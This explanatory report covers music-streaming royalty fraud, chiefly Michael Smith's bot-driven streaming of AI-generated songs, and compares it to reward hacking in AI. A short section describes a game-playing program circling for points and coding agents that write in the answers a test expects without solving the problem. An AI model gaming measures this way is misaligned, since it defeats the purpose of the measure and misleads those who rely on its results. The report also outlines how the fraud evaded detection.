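# AI-Generated Music, Bot Listeners and Royalty Fraud as Real-World Reward Hacking

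## How do plays become royalties, and what is reward hacking?

Royalty fraud in music streaming means collecting royalties on plays that nobody chose to hear. Services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer pay music owners according to how many plays each track gets. A fraudster uploads tracks, has automated accounts play them, and collects the royalties. The industry calls this artificial streaming, or stream manipulation. McEvoy (2025) writes in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* that the practice is as old as the platforms. Using software to make the music as well is newer. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), accused Smith, a musician, of taking more than $10 million with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Houghton (2026) reports in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* that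 a court has since sentenced Smith and that the US Copyright Office has opened an inquiry into fake streams.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a similar problem, which is scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what its designers meant it to track. In streaming, the measure is the number of plays and the reward is money. How well the comparison holds depends largely on how services count plays and convert them into payments.

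### Where a subscription fee goes

Spotify alone paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Hellman's *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026). Most of that money came from monthly subscription fees. An individual Premium subscription in the US rose to $12.99 a month in February 2026, according to TheWrap's *Spotify to Raise Premium Prices Across US Subscription Tiers*. Spotify first deducts money it collects but does not keep, such as taxes, card-processing fees and sales commissions. By Spotify's account, roughly two-thirds of its music revenue then goes to rights holders, and of that share, around four-fifths is for recordings and one-fifth for songwriting. Ignoring the deductions, about $6.93 of the $12.99 goes to recordings, $1.73 to songwriting and $4.33 to Spotify.

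Each play earns two royalties, one for the recording and one for the song, because the law treats them as separate property. When a singer covers somebody else's song, she or her record company owns the new recording, while the songwriter or his publisher still owns the words and melody.

The recording royalty takes the shorter route. The service pays the record company, which pays the artist according to their contract. Under a traditional deal, the company keeps the larger part. Artists without a record company use a distributor, a business that delivers their recordings to the streaming services and passes the royalties back. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* names DistroKid and TuneCore as popular distributors and says an artist might pay them only a small fee and keep the vast majority of the money. Distributors matter for fraud because they let an unknown uploader reach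 the big services without first having to interest a record company in the music.

Songwriting money in the US splits again into performance and mechanical royalties. Performance royalties are for the right to perform a song publicly. They go from the service to performing rights organisations such as ASCAP and BMI, or sometimes directly to the rights owner. Mechanical royalties are for the right to reproduce and distribute the song. The most relevant body for this report is the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), a non-profit that collects digital mechanical royalties from the services and pays them to songwriters and publishers. The MLC's *The Digital Music Royalties Landscape* also lists SoundExchange, which newcomers often confuse with The MLC. SoundExchange handles recordings on non-interactive services such as digital radio, so it isn't involved in the payment when a listener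 picks a track on Spotify.

Record companies and services negotiate the recording royalty by contract. For mechanical royalties there is a public formula, which eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations*, from the online edition of the US federal regulations, sets out in four steps:

1. Take a percentage of the service's revenue, 15.3 percent in 2026, or an alternative figure tied to what the service spends on recordings, whichever is greater.
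2. Subtract the performance royalties that the service owes.
3. Check the remainder against a minimum per subscriber, where one applies, and use the higher figure.
4. Divide this pool by the number of plays, then multiply by the plays of each song.

(Spotify's round figures imply about 13 percent for songwriting, but they are not specific to the US.) Suppose a service has revenue of $100 million and owes $6 million in performance royalties. If the percentage of revenue applies and no minimum does, $9.3 million remains for mechanical royalties. With three billion plays, each play earns the songwriter's side 0.31 cents in mechanical royalties. The MLC calculates this from figures the services report, including the play counts.

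### The pro-rata formula

The fourth step is an example of pro-rata payment, in which all subscribers' fees go into one pool and each track takes a share equal to its share of all plays. Recording royalties generally work the same way. In words, a track's pay is the pool multiplied by the track's plays and divided by everybody's plays. In symbols, where *P* is the pool, *n* the plays of one track and *N* the plays of all tracks together:

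**pay = P × n ÷ N**

Spotify calls the fraction *n ÷ N* "streamshare". If an artist accounts for 1 percent of all streams in a country in a given month, the artist's record company or distributor receives 1 percent of the recording royalties that Spotify pays there. There is no fixed price per play. A per-play rate is the royalty pool divided by the number of plays, so it changes when either does. The indictment of Smith puts the usual rate at less than a cent.

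One consequence surprises many subscribers. The $6.93 does not follow the listener's own choices. Somebody who spends the whole month with one folk singer still pays into the common pool, and the folk singer gets a sliver of it. An account that plays ten times as much music directs ten times as much money for the same fee. (Under the main alternative, user-centric payment, the service would split each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that this subscriber played.)

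This feature makes fake plays profitable. A small service might have 100 subscribers, who each contribute $7 a month to the recording pool and play 1,000 tracks. With $700 in the pool and 100,000 plays, each play earns 0.7 cents. A faker then opens five accounts, pays the normal subscription for each, and has software play his own tracks 8,000 times per account.

| | Before | With five bot accounts |
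|---|---|---|
| Recording pool | $700 | $735 |
| All plays | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Pay per play | 0.7 cents | 0.525 cents |
| A song with 1,000 genuine plays | $7.00 | $5.25 |
| All genuine artists together | $700 | $525 |
| The faker | $0 | $210 |

The faker pays $64.95 for five subscriptions at $12.99 each and earns $210 before any distributor's fee. If he owned the songs, he would collect songwriting royalties too. The genuine artists have lost a quarter of their income, although their listeners played as much as before.

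A single fake play works the same way on a smaller scale. It would take about 0.7 cents from the original pool, spread across every genuine track on the service, so no artist could find the loss in a royalty statement. The service still pays out the same fraction of its revenue, and it keeps about a third of the fees from the bot accounts for as long as they go undetected. Other musicians and songwriters bear the direct loss, a point also made in the indictment.

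### What counts as a play

The industry convention is to count a play after 30 seconds. Spotify's *How your streams are counted* uses that threshold for songs and videos. For US mechanical royalties, eCFR's *Regulations of General Application* defines a "Play" as lasting at least 30 seconds, or the full length of a shorter track.

The same definition excludes any play that results from "User Manipulation", which covers both bots and click farms (people paid to press play), so no songwriting royalty is due on those plays. But a service can exclude only the fake plays it detects. Spotify says that streams it detects as artificial earn nothing. Undetected fake plays are counted with the rest.

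The 30-second threshold also invites a cruder trick, which is to split recordings into very short tracks. Past 30 seconds, extra length adds almost nothing. US mechanical royalties give some credit for long tracks, counting a song of between five and six minutes as 1.2 plays and longer songs as more, but a four-minute song earns no more than a 31-second one. An hour of listening therefore produces 15 plays with four-minute songs and 120 with 30-second tracks. Fortune (2023) reported Spotify's complaint that "bad actors" were cutting rain sounds, whale song and white noise into consecutive 30-second tracks, because people leave such sounds on for hours and hardly notice where one track ends. These listeners were real and probably heard the sounds they wanted, but the splitting inflated the play count.

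### A play as a proxy for listening

A proxy is what somebody measures and rewards in place of what they want. Machine learning depends on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples such as user ratings, a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing automated tests, a proxy for working code. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the proxy, so it can strengthen the wrong behaviour when scoring well doesn't achieve the real aim.

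The boat race is an old and simple example, which researchers at the AI company DeepMind included in a collection of such cases. A program controlled a boat in a racing game, and its developers wanted it to complete the race. But power-ups along the way also earned points, and the program learned to drive in circles collecting them. It need not have understood what a race was, or meant to cheat. Only the score entered into the training, and circling was good for the score. (Present-day coding agents do something similar when they write in the answers that a test expects without solving the problem.)

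Plays are a proxy for listening, roughly as the boat's points were a proxy for finishing the race. Subscribers pay to hear music, and dividing their money by plays is meant to reward the music people want to hear. But no service can observe a person listening. Its servers can record that an account received at least 30 seconds of a track, and that record looks much the same for an attentive fan, a phone left playing in an empty room, and a script. This usually matters little, because people who play music mostly listen to it. It becomes a problem when someone has a reason to produce plays without listeners, and paying a royalty on every play gives them one.

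The funk band Vulfpeck demonstrated this publicly in March 2014, when it released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, on Spotify and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. The Independent noted that every track ran for 31 or 32 seconds, just long enough to count as a play. According to Michigan Public's *How this Ann Arbor band got $20,000 from Spotify* (2014), the keyboardist and drummer Jack Stratton told fans that Spotify paid half a cent per play, so playing the album overnight would earn about $4. The band promised to spend the money on a free tour of the places where people had streamed the album most.

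Spotify removed *Sleepify* in April, after about seven weeks, telling the band that it broke the service's terms. A spokesman called it "a clever stunt". By then, according to Motherboard's *The Silent Spotify Album 'Sleepify' Made $20,000 in Royalties*, other people had begun to submit silent albums. Spotify still paid $19,655.55 for 5.5 million plays, or about 0.36 cents each, somewhat less than Stratton's half a cent. The free concerts went ahead that autumn.

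*Sleepify* differs from the frauds in that nobody lied. The band announced what it was doing, and real people with real accounts chose to press play. According to the indictment, Smith opened accounts under false names and repeatedly denied manipulating streams. This difference doesn't affect how the formula divides royalties. Five and a half million plays of silence were paid from the same pool as everyone else's music and reduced everyone else's share.

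The stunt also gives an idea of how hard it used to be to fake plays. Silent tracks were easy to make, but 5.5 million plays of a 31-second track come to roughly 6,000 eight-hour nights of listening, and Vulfpeck needed a loyal following and the promise of free concerts to get them. A fraudster also needs tracks and listeners, and needs a great many tracks because an unknown song that suddenly gets millions of plays attracts attention. Software can now supply both. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, meaning recordings that a music-generating model has produced from start to finish. McEvoy reports that fraudsters now also use AI to create and manage bot accounts, which are streaming accounts whose plays are run by a program.

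## What did Michael Smith do, and why did it work for seven years?

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran bot accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from 2017 to 2024 and collected millions of dollars in royalties on their plays. Before that, he had spent years trying to build a career as a recording artist, according to Stereogum. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (agreeing with others to obtain money by deception over electronic communications). This was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the US, though Danish authorities had already prosecuted one (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*).

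Much of the public detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, which sets out a grand jury's accusations. Prosecutors never had to prove them at trial because Smith pleaded guilty. He has admitted to less than the indictment alleges, and the difference matters most for the other people it describes.

### Accounts, plays and royalties

The indictment sets out three stages. Smith created accounts, had software play his songs on them without a break, and collected the royalties.

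Creating the accounts took the most labour. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, often under invented names, and used them to register streaming accounts. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He paid people in the US and abroad to type in the details, and in May 2017 he told one helper to make up names and addresses, keep them the same within each family, and make everyone over 18.

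Smith wanted family plans because they were the cheapest way to buy many accounts, according to the music business news service CMU. The savings left him more of the royalties as profit.

Thousands of subscriptions on one card would have looked suspicious, so Smith used a Manhattan company that supplied debit cards for businesses to give their employees. He gave it the names of dozens of made-up employees, which matched the names on the bot accounts. Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved $1.3 million of royalties onto these cards through a bank account in the name of SMH Entertainment. Some of the royalties thus went back to the streaming services as subscription fees. Prosecutors charged this separately, as conspiracy to launder money.

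Smith automated the listening with crude methods. He rented virtual computers from cloud companies, opened the services' ordinary web players in browser tabs, and ran macros, small pieces of code that kept the songs playing. The AI in this case made songs, fairly basic ones at first, and nothing in the indictment suggests that AI also ran the accounts. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) nonetheless says that Smith exploited "super intelligence technology".

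On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the operation could do:

**52 cloud accounts × 20 bot accounts × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day**

At 636 plays a day, each of Smith's accounts would start a new song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. He assumed an average royalty of half a cent per play and projected income of $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year. The projection turned out to be about right. In June 2019 he told his partners that the fake plays were bringing in around $110,000 a month, or $1.32 million a year.

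The fraud charge depends on deception, and prosecutors found it at every stage. The streaming services' terms banned bots, and Smith accepted those terms under thousands of false names. His distributors had similar rules. One, based in Florida, made customers promise not to inflate plays, which it called "juicing", and Smith agreed in March 2023.

### Why he needed so many songs

At first Smith didn't have enough songs for his bots to play. His lawyers say he ran bots on his own catalogue in 2017, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). That catalogue was small, so a large number of fake plays would have looked suspicious. If he had owned 100 songs, 661,440 plays a day would have given each of them about 2.4 million plays a year, which is a lot for an unknown musician. The indictment says he also used a music publicist's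 catalogue, and later tried selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither gave him nearly enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company. He started running fake plays of AI-generated songs around October, and by the 18th he reported hundreds of thousands of plays. The promoter, who had called these early plays a "proof of concept", replied that "we've proved the model works."

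A contract followed on 1 February 2019. The company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would own them outright. In return he would provide the titles and artist names and pay the company $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the $2,000 minimum, a song cost him between 20 cents and $2. The 15 percent took over once revenue passed about $13,300 a month. (In June 2019 Smith wrote that the chief executive and the promoter were getting 10 percent each. The indictment does not explain the difference.)

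Those involved seem to have known the songs were poor. "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music' ;)", the chief executive wrote to Smith in March 2019, according to the indictment. The songs typically arrived as files with random letters and numbers for names. Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event". In August 2020 the chief executive reported that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and could include vocals. Prosecutors say the improvement made detection less likely, which is plausible if a service examined the recordings. But in his emails, Smith worried about the number of songs and hardly at all about how they sounded.

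Smith needed many tracks so that he could spread the fake plays across them without any single track looking abnormal. On 4 October 2018 he wrote in an email that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" to avoid trouble with "the powers that be". In December he wanted a lot of songs quickly, to get around the anti-fraud policies that "these guys are all using now". In May 2019 he wrote, "I can't run the bots without content," and added that when one song got too many streams, "it comes down."

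In the indictment, prosecutors use the example of a billion fake plays to explain why Smith spread plays across many songs. They say a billion plays of one song would raise suspicion, but over tens of thousands of songs, each would be streamed only "a couple of times". The arithmetic is mistaken, since a billion plays over 10,000 songs is 100,000 plays each, and over 100,000 songs it is still 10,000 each.

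Smith's own totals give a better idea of how thin the plays were. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams since 2019. The indictment puts the number of songs only in the hundreds of thousands, so the average is uncertain:

| If he had | Plays per song | Plays per song per day, over five years | Earnings per song at 0.3 cents a play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 songs | 20,000 | 11 | $60 |
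| 500,000 songs | 8,000 | 4 | $24 |

(The 0.3 cents comes from the same boast, which put the royalties at $12 million. Songs that he added late had less time to collect their plays, so their daily figures would be higher.)

Most of Smith's songs would have looked ordinary individually, because an obscure song with a few loyal listeners might also get a handful of plays a day across several services. It was unusual for one man to own hundreds of thousands of such songs, but someone had to add them up to notice.

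### The warnings and his answers

Several companies did become suspicious, the first of them within about a year. The indictment leaves all of them unnamed except The MLC.

| When | What happened | How Smith answered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A Manhattan distributor told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. | He asked it to release the song anyway and said he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud". |
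| October 2018 | The same distributor had received reports of abuse from several services and said it planned to remove all his releases. | "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!" He asked how to appeal. |
| March 2019 | A streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed streaming fraud. | He told the distributor that he had done "NOTHING" to inflate the plays. He then wrote to the service itself, demanding proof and the return of his music. |
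| March and April 2023 | The MLC stopped paying him and confronted him. | His representatives denied any manipulation and said that he had written the songs himself. |

At least one service took down Smith's music and stopped a payment before prosecutors charged him in September 2024, but this didn't stop him. In 2019 he demanded that a service "reinstate" his music and complained that it had withheld his money. His remark in May that an overplayed song "comes down" also suggests that he had seen it happen. Novaknown's claim that the services kept paying until he was charged is therefore too strong. It is unclear from the indictment whether the Manhattan distributor carried out its plan to remove everything.

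The early warnings seem to have concerned a small part of his music. The distributor's first message was about a single song, and in March 2019 Smith was defending "my two albums". By then he was also using bots to stream AI-generated songs under many other artists' names. A service could have removed both albums without affecting most of his income.

Novaknown argues that the October 2018 warning showed Smith how to avoid the next one, but the dates don't quite establish that. The indictment places the warning only "in or about" that month, so it may have come after his email of 4 October about small amounts of streams. The March warning is a better candidate, because it concerned one song that already looked wrong. By December he was writing about policies that the companies were "all using now", so he was at least watching the controls and adjusting to them. Checks on individual songs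 gave him a reason to buy more songs, which AI made cheap.

He could also switch distributors. The indictment mentions three, and the one in Florida accepted his promise of good behaviour more than four years after the one in Manhattan had accused him of fraud. In this record, a service alerts a distributor, but no distributor alerts another. Smith's replies probably helped him too. He denied everything, asked for proof, and complained that nobody gave him any. Such a complaint is hard to answer because a company that suspects fraud has reason to keep its detection methods secret. The musician may also be telling the truth, since a real artist can hire a promoter without knowing that the promoter uses bots. Smith used this excuse in 2019, telling the service that he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate".

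The MLC went furthest, saying in a statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide that it had "identified the fraud early" and stopped Smith from diverting mechanical royalties. "Early" overstates it, since this was in the spring of 2023, about six years after the scheme began, although The MLC's role was created by a 2018 law. The MLC could also withhold only mechanical royalties, a small part of the total. Most of the money came from recording royalties, which never pass through The MLC.

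The MLC's exchange with Smith's representatives shows a weakness in spreading streams across many songs. One representative wrote that another had explained to The MLC how Smith was "able to compose and record music so quickly", so The MLC had evidently wondered about it. Under the 2019 contract, Smith was receiving between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, or roughly 33 to 330 a day. Each additional song helped the others look normal, but the growing total made Smith look less like a songwriter. A check on single tracks would miss that total, while an organisation that pays songwriters had a better chance of noticing it.

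The representatives insisted that none of the works were computer-generated. "Mike is the 'human' author!" one wrote in March 2023. They also said Smith's promoters worked for the major record companies and used only legitimate, industry-standard methods. The indictment says that these statements were false and that Smith knew it, but doesn't say whether the representatives also knew.

### How large the scheme became

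In April 2023, when The MLC had already begun asking questions, bots on family-plan accounts played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music, according to the Justice Department figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. That number made headlines, and was nearly nine times the 9.3 million plays that Novaknown reports for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue that month.

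These numbers don't support the claim in IBTimes UK's *Man Who Used AI Songs and 10,000 Bots to Out-Stream Taylor Swift* (2026) that Smith beat Swift overall. They cover one service, one month and one type of subscription, the type Smith usually bought. Swift's listeners also use individual plans and other services. The comparison shows that fake plays made up a remarkable amount of the family-plan listening on YouTube Music, but it is weak evidence of who was more popular overall.

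The 80.9 million plays in a month come to about 2.7 million a day, four times what Smith had estimated for his whole operation in 2017. At his old rate of 636 plays per account, that would take some 4,200 accounts. This fits with the indictment's figure of up to 10,000 accounts across all services, though Smith may have changed the rate by then. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) also reports the 80.9 million. Spreading plays across many songs could not hide this total, because it counts everything Smith owned. The public accounts of the case do not establish whether anyone at YouTube Music had added up the plays at the time.

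Three different sums of money appear in reports of the case.

- **More than $10 million** is what prosecutors alleged in 2024. Neumeister (2024) reported it for the Associated Press when Smith was under arrest.
- **$12 million** is Smith's own figure, from the email of February 2024 in which he boasted of 4 billion streams. It covers what his "existing music" had generated since 2019.
- **$8,091,843.64** is what he agreed to forfeit when he pleaded guilty.

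The forfeiture figure is the most reliable measure of what Smith took, since he accepted it in a legal agreement and had good reason to argue it down. It doesn't necessarily mean that he exaggerated in the email. Some of the royalties that music generates can fail to reach its owner, because a distributor keeps a fee or a service withholds payment, and Smith was sharing the proceeds with two other people. Subtracting the 10 percent that each of them was receiving in 2019 would reduce $10 million to $8 million, but this may be a coincidence. Tom's Hardware calls the forfeiture a fine, but forfeiture means giving up the proceeds of a crime, while a fine would be an additional punishment.

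### What he admitted

The indictment charged Smith with one count each of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to the single count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud before Judge John G. Koeltl in Manhattan. The maximum sentence is five years, according to Stereogum.

By pleading guilty, Smith admitted that he had agreed with others to carry out a fraud, and he accepted the forfeiture. His lawyers also acknowledged that he ran bots on his own catalogue in 2017. Cooke reports that he told the judge at his sentencing, "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners". He did not plead guilty to money laundering, so the account of the $1.3 million and the debit cards remains an allegation for that charge. Many smaller details call for the same caution. The emails are strong evidence because they are dated and in Smith's own words,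 but prosecutors chose which parts to quote.

None of the people around Smith has admitted anything in this case. The indictment charges only Smith and refers to four alleged co-conspirators by number: the helper who made accounts, the music publicist, the chief executive and the promoter. Novaknown cites a report in the music magazine *Billboard* that hundreds of Smith's songs listed the chief executive of an AI music company as a co-writer. That executive said he was shocked, and Novaknown reports that prosecutors have not charged him. A writing credit doesn't show that he knew about the bots. The indictment describes emails in which Smith discussed fake plays with the chief executive it leaves unnamed, but no court has tested what that person understood or agreed to.

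### The argument over the sentence

Judge Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026. *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026) reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release and the forfeiture. According to Complex, the plea agreement had given a range of 46 to 57 months in prison. Prosecutors wanted nearly four years, and IBTimes UK reports that even the probation office, which advises the judge, had suggested two years.

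Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time, arguing mainly that he had hardly hurt anyone. They called the losses "a drop in an ocean", Novaknown reports, and said that no individual artist or songwriter had suffered meaningful financial harm.

As arithmetic this is fair. Smith's $8.09 million over seven years averages about $1.16 million a year, while Spotify alone paid out more than $11 billion in 2025. Set against that sum, he took about one hundredth of one percent, and an artist who earned $10,000 a year from streaming would have lost about a dollar. (Payouts were smaller in earlier years, but Smith was also drawing on three other large services.)

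It is a weaker argument about blame. Smith's emails are about spreading plays over songs to get past the services' controls. The pro-rata pool spread the losses over artists without any effort from him. Novaknown therefore goes too far in the other direction when it says that he spread the theft thin so that no victim would notice, and that his emails prove it. Judge Koeltl, as Novaknown quotes him, said "The victims are the artists," and together they lost the full amount whether or not Smith meant to spread the losses.

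In a letter asking for leniency, the defence also argued that artificial streaming "has been used throughout the business, including by major labels and publishers", and that the court should not punish one man for the "ills of an industry". Smith's lawyers had an obvious interest in making this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with what his side had said before. In 2023 his representatives assured The MLC that his promoters' methods were legitimate because the major companies used the same promoters. Three years later his lawyers cited the major companies' practices as evidence that cheating was widespread. If the claim is true, it might explain why Smith thought he could get away with it, and it could bear on whether his punishment was fair compared with other people's, but it wouldn't give him a right to the money.

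Finally, Smith's lawyers said that the "enormous media attention" would discourage other fraudsters even if he didn't go to prison. Prosecutors and music industry groups disagreed. One of those groups, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". Publicity about a man who took $8 million and stayed out of prison might not have changed that perception much. It is hard to say whether his 18-month sentence will change it, since someone considering the same fraud would also have to guess how likely prosecution is, and Smith's conviction was the first of its kind in the country.

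Prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo put more weight on how long the scheme had lasted and on the lies Smith told when services questioned him. He told the judge that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong". Judge Koeltl also emphasized the length of the scheme and called the fraud "extremely serious", but he gave Smith a much shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted. Smith, in tears, said he would accept whatever punishment the court imposed. He hopes to work in audio production after prison and use the income to pay back the $8 million.

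## Who else has been prosecuted or sued over fake streams?

Very few people have faced criminal charges for faking plays of music. Besides Smith's, the best-documented prosecutions are one in Denmark, which ended in a prison sentence, and one in Brazil, where prosecutors have brought charges but no verdict is public. The record industry has also filed civil suits, mostly against websites that sell fake plays.

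### Denmark: 689 tracks and 69 accounts

The Danish fraud began about four years before Smith's. According to the Danish Rights Alliance's *Dane Sentenced to 1,5 years in prison in Historic Streaming Fraud Case* (2024), a man from East Jutland generated fake plays of 689 tracks between 2013 and 2016. He released all of them under his own name, but 37 were edited copies of other musicians' music. The Rights Alliance, which acts for Danish musicians, songwriters and record companies, reported him in 2018.

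He used only 69 accounts across all services, including 20 on Spotify, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*. Smith expected each of his own accounts to earn about $3.18 a day. At that rate, 69 accounts would earn about $80,000 a year. Three or four years of this would come to roughly the 2 million kroner ($290,000) that prosecutors proved at the first trial, out of the 4.38 million they had alleged.

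For a time the fake plays made him the 46th highest-earning musician in Denmark, below Anne Linnet and above Lars Lilholt, two well-known Danish singers, although no radio or television station had ever broadcast his music. Because he put everything under one name, instead of hiding the total behind invented artist names as Smith did, anyone who compared his royalties with his reputation had reason to be suspicious.

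In March 2024 a court in Aarhus convicted a Danish music executive of aggravated data fraud and copyright infringement and sentenced him to 18 months. CMU's *Prison sentence for unnamed Danish music executive* (2024) called it possibly the first prison sentence anywhere for music streaming fraud. He appealed, and in February 2025 the Western High Court raised the sentence to two years. It found that he had taken at least 3.5 million kroner (about $483,000), according to the Danish Rights Alliance's *High Court Increases Sentence in Streaming Fraud Case* (2025). The court confiscated 1.5 million kroner from him and 2 million from his company, and fined the company another 300,000. He still has to serve only three months, as under the original sentence.

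Accounts of the case differ on two points. CMU's *Danish High Court increases streaming fraudster's sentence after appeal review* (2025) dates the fraud from 2013 to 2019. Those dates would help explain the larger sum on appeal, but they would also mean that he continued after the Rights Alliance had reported him. CMU also says many of the tracks were altered versions of other artists' recordings, but 37 of the 689 tracks is about 5 percent. The Rights Alliance says the case did not involve AI-generated music "as far as we know".

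The musicians who lost money have not yet recovered any of it through the case. The High Court left their compensation claims to a separate civil suit, and Maria Fredenslund, the head of the Rights Alliance, fears that in practice they may never recover anything. Pro-rata payment probably makes such claims harder because each musician loses only a small amount.

### Brazil: stolen songs and some AI

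In December 2024, prosecutors in the Brazilian state of Goiás arrested a country musician as part of Operation Out of Tune. They accuse him of uploading more than 400 fake tracks to Spotify and generating over 28 million plays. IFPI's *Brazilian authorities execute anti-streaming manipulation Operation Out of Tune* (2025), a statement from the record industry's international trade body, puts his income from the plays at more than $65,000. The authorities seized assets worth over $400,000, so either they have traced only part of his earnings or he had other money.

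He allegedly took 36 of the tracks, all by local composers, from promotional WhatsApp groups. Investigators also found that he had used AI to generate music, but the charges didn't cover this when IFPI published its statement in March 2025. CMU's *Streaming fraud in the spotlight again as charges brought over scam* (2025) suggests that the AI came later than the stolen songs. The number of AI-generated tracks among the 400 is not public.

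The regional newspaper Tribuna de Minas' *Pai do filho de Marilia Mendonca aparece em esquema de roubo* adds that he set up 209 fake artist profiles with forged documents and ran the plays on computers in a mansion in the state of Pernambuco. The article reports that he confessed during the investigation and that the authorities later released him from custody. It also cites an estimate that artists and composers lost more than 6 million reais, or about $1 million. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because 28 million plays would have to pay about 3.6 cents each to cost other musicians $1 million, compared with 0.23 cents based on IFPI's numbers.

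| Case | Source of the tracks | Source of the plays | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 689 tracks, including 37 altered copies; no known AI | Bots on 69 accounts | At least $483,000 | Two years, with three months to serve |
| US (Smith) | Hundreds of thousands of tracks, mostly AI-generated | Bots on up to 10,000 accounts | $8.09 million forfeited | 18 months in prison |
| Brazil | More than 400 tracks, including 36 stolen songs and an unknown number made with AI | Computers in a "stream farm" | More than $65,000 | Charges, no reported verdict |

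Only Smith's case rests mainly on the pairing of generated music with bots. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, quotes IFPI's Melissa Morgia calling AI "the ultimate enabler" of streaming fraud. The Danish case shows that a fraudster could do well without it, at least on a smaller scale. AI seems to have made the biggest difference to spreading. The Danish tracks earned about $700 each and the Brazilian ones at most about $160, while Smith's own figures imply somewhere between $24 and $60 a song. (These schemes ran in different years and on different services, so the comparison is rough.)

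AI-generated tracks also help the fraudster because they have no previous owner. A composer in Goiás could come across his own song under a stranger's name and complain, but an AI-generated track like "Zygotic Washstands" was unlikely to draw such a complaint.

### Suits against sellers of plays

Smith and the Danish executive ran their own bots, but other people buy fake plays from websites that sell them openly, often alongside followers and likes. These sites are easier to find than a secret bot operation because they have to advertise. CMU reports that the music industry has sued such companies in several countries.

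Brazil has been especially active. In April 2025 the cybercrime unit of the São Paulo prosecutor's office acted against JustAnotherPanel, a global wholesaler that gave many smaller sites the technical means to sell fake streams. The unit obtained a court order blocking it in Brazil, according to Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI applauds 'landmark' Brazil court ruling in streaming fraud case*. Targeting a wholesaler makes sense because closing one small reseller leaves its supplier free to work with others. But the order does not block JustAnotherPanel in other countries.

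A second campaign, Operation Authentica, targets the local sites and had reached 38 of them by July 2025. That month it produced its first ruling, against Seguidores Marketing Digital, a company that generated fake followers, likes and streams for Spotify, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram (IFPI, *Operation Authentica gains momentum as Brazil court makes first landmark ruling*, 2025). A São Paulo court also ruled against Boom de Seguidores, which sold plays on Spotify, SoundCloud and YouTube Music. Music Week's *IFPI welcomes latest Brazilian court ruling against streaming fraud operator* reports that the judge ordered a permanent block on the site's domain and any related ones, so that the seller cannot reopen under a new address. A higher court could still change this first-instance ruling.

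The Brazilian courts relied on consumer law. They reasoned that bought plays and followers give the public a false idea of how popular something is, and that selling them is misleading advertising, whether the buyer wanted royalties or only wanted to look successful. In Germany, the industry has won orders against sellers under unfair competition law, which protects honest businesses from rivals who compete by deception.

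Neither approach would have done much about Smith's main scheme, since he had no need of a website that sold plays.

### The suit against Spotify

In November 2025 the rapper RBX filed a proposed class action against Spotify in a federal court in California, on behalf of artists and other rights holders. He alleges that Spotify let bots generate billions of plays, and that it had a motive to do so because larger audience figures help it sell advertising. Spotify would not discuss the suit but denied that it benefits from artificial streaming. It said it removes fake streams, withholds royalties and charges penalties.

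The payment formula partly supports RBX's argument about motive, since Spotify keeps its usual share of the fees from bot accounts until it catches them. But a motive doesn't show that Spotify tolerated the bots. Even a service that tries hard to detect bots will miss some, so fake plays alone don't prove that Spotify neglected the problem. RBX would need evidence of what the company knew and what it could reasonably have done.

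### What exactly is illegal

Prosecutors and claimants have had to pursue fake plays under laws that mostly have nothing to do with music. The US government charged Smith with wire fraud, which requires deception, and his false names and denials met that requirement. *Sleepify* involved no lies, so it would have been much harder to prosecute this way.

Under Danish law, data fraud means unlawfully influencing the result of data processing for gain, for example by adding or changing data. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a person was deceived. The law therefore fits bot streaming well, since a computer counts the plays and calculates the royalties, often before any human has looked at them. Prosecutors could also charge copyright infringement because 37 tracks had been copied. A fraudster who used only AI-generated tracks and copied no one's recordings would be less exposed to the copyright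 charge.

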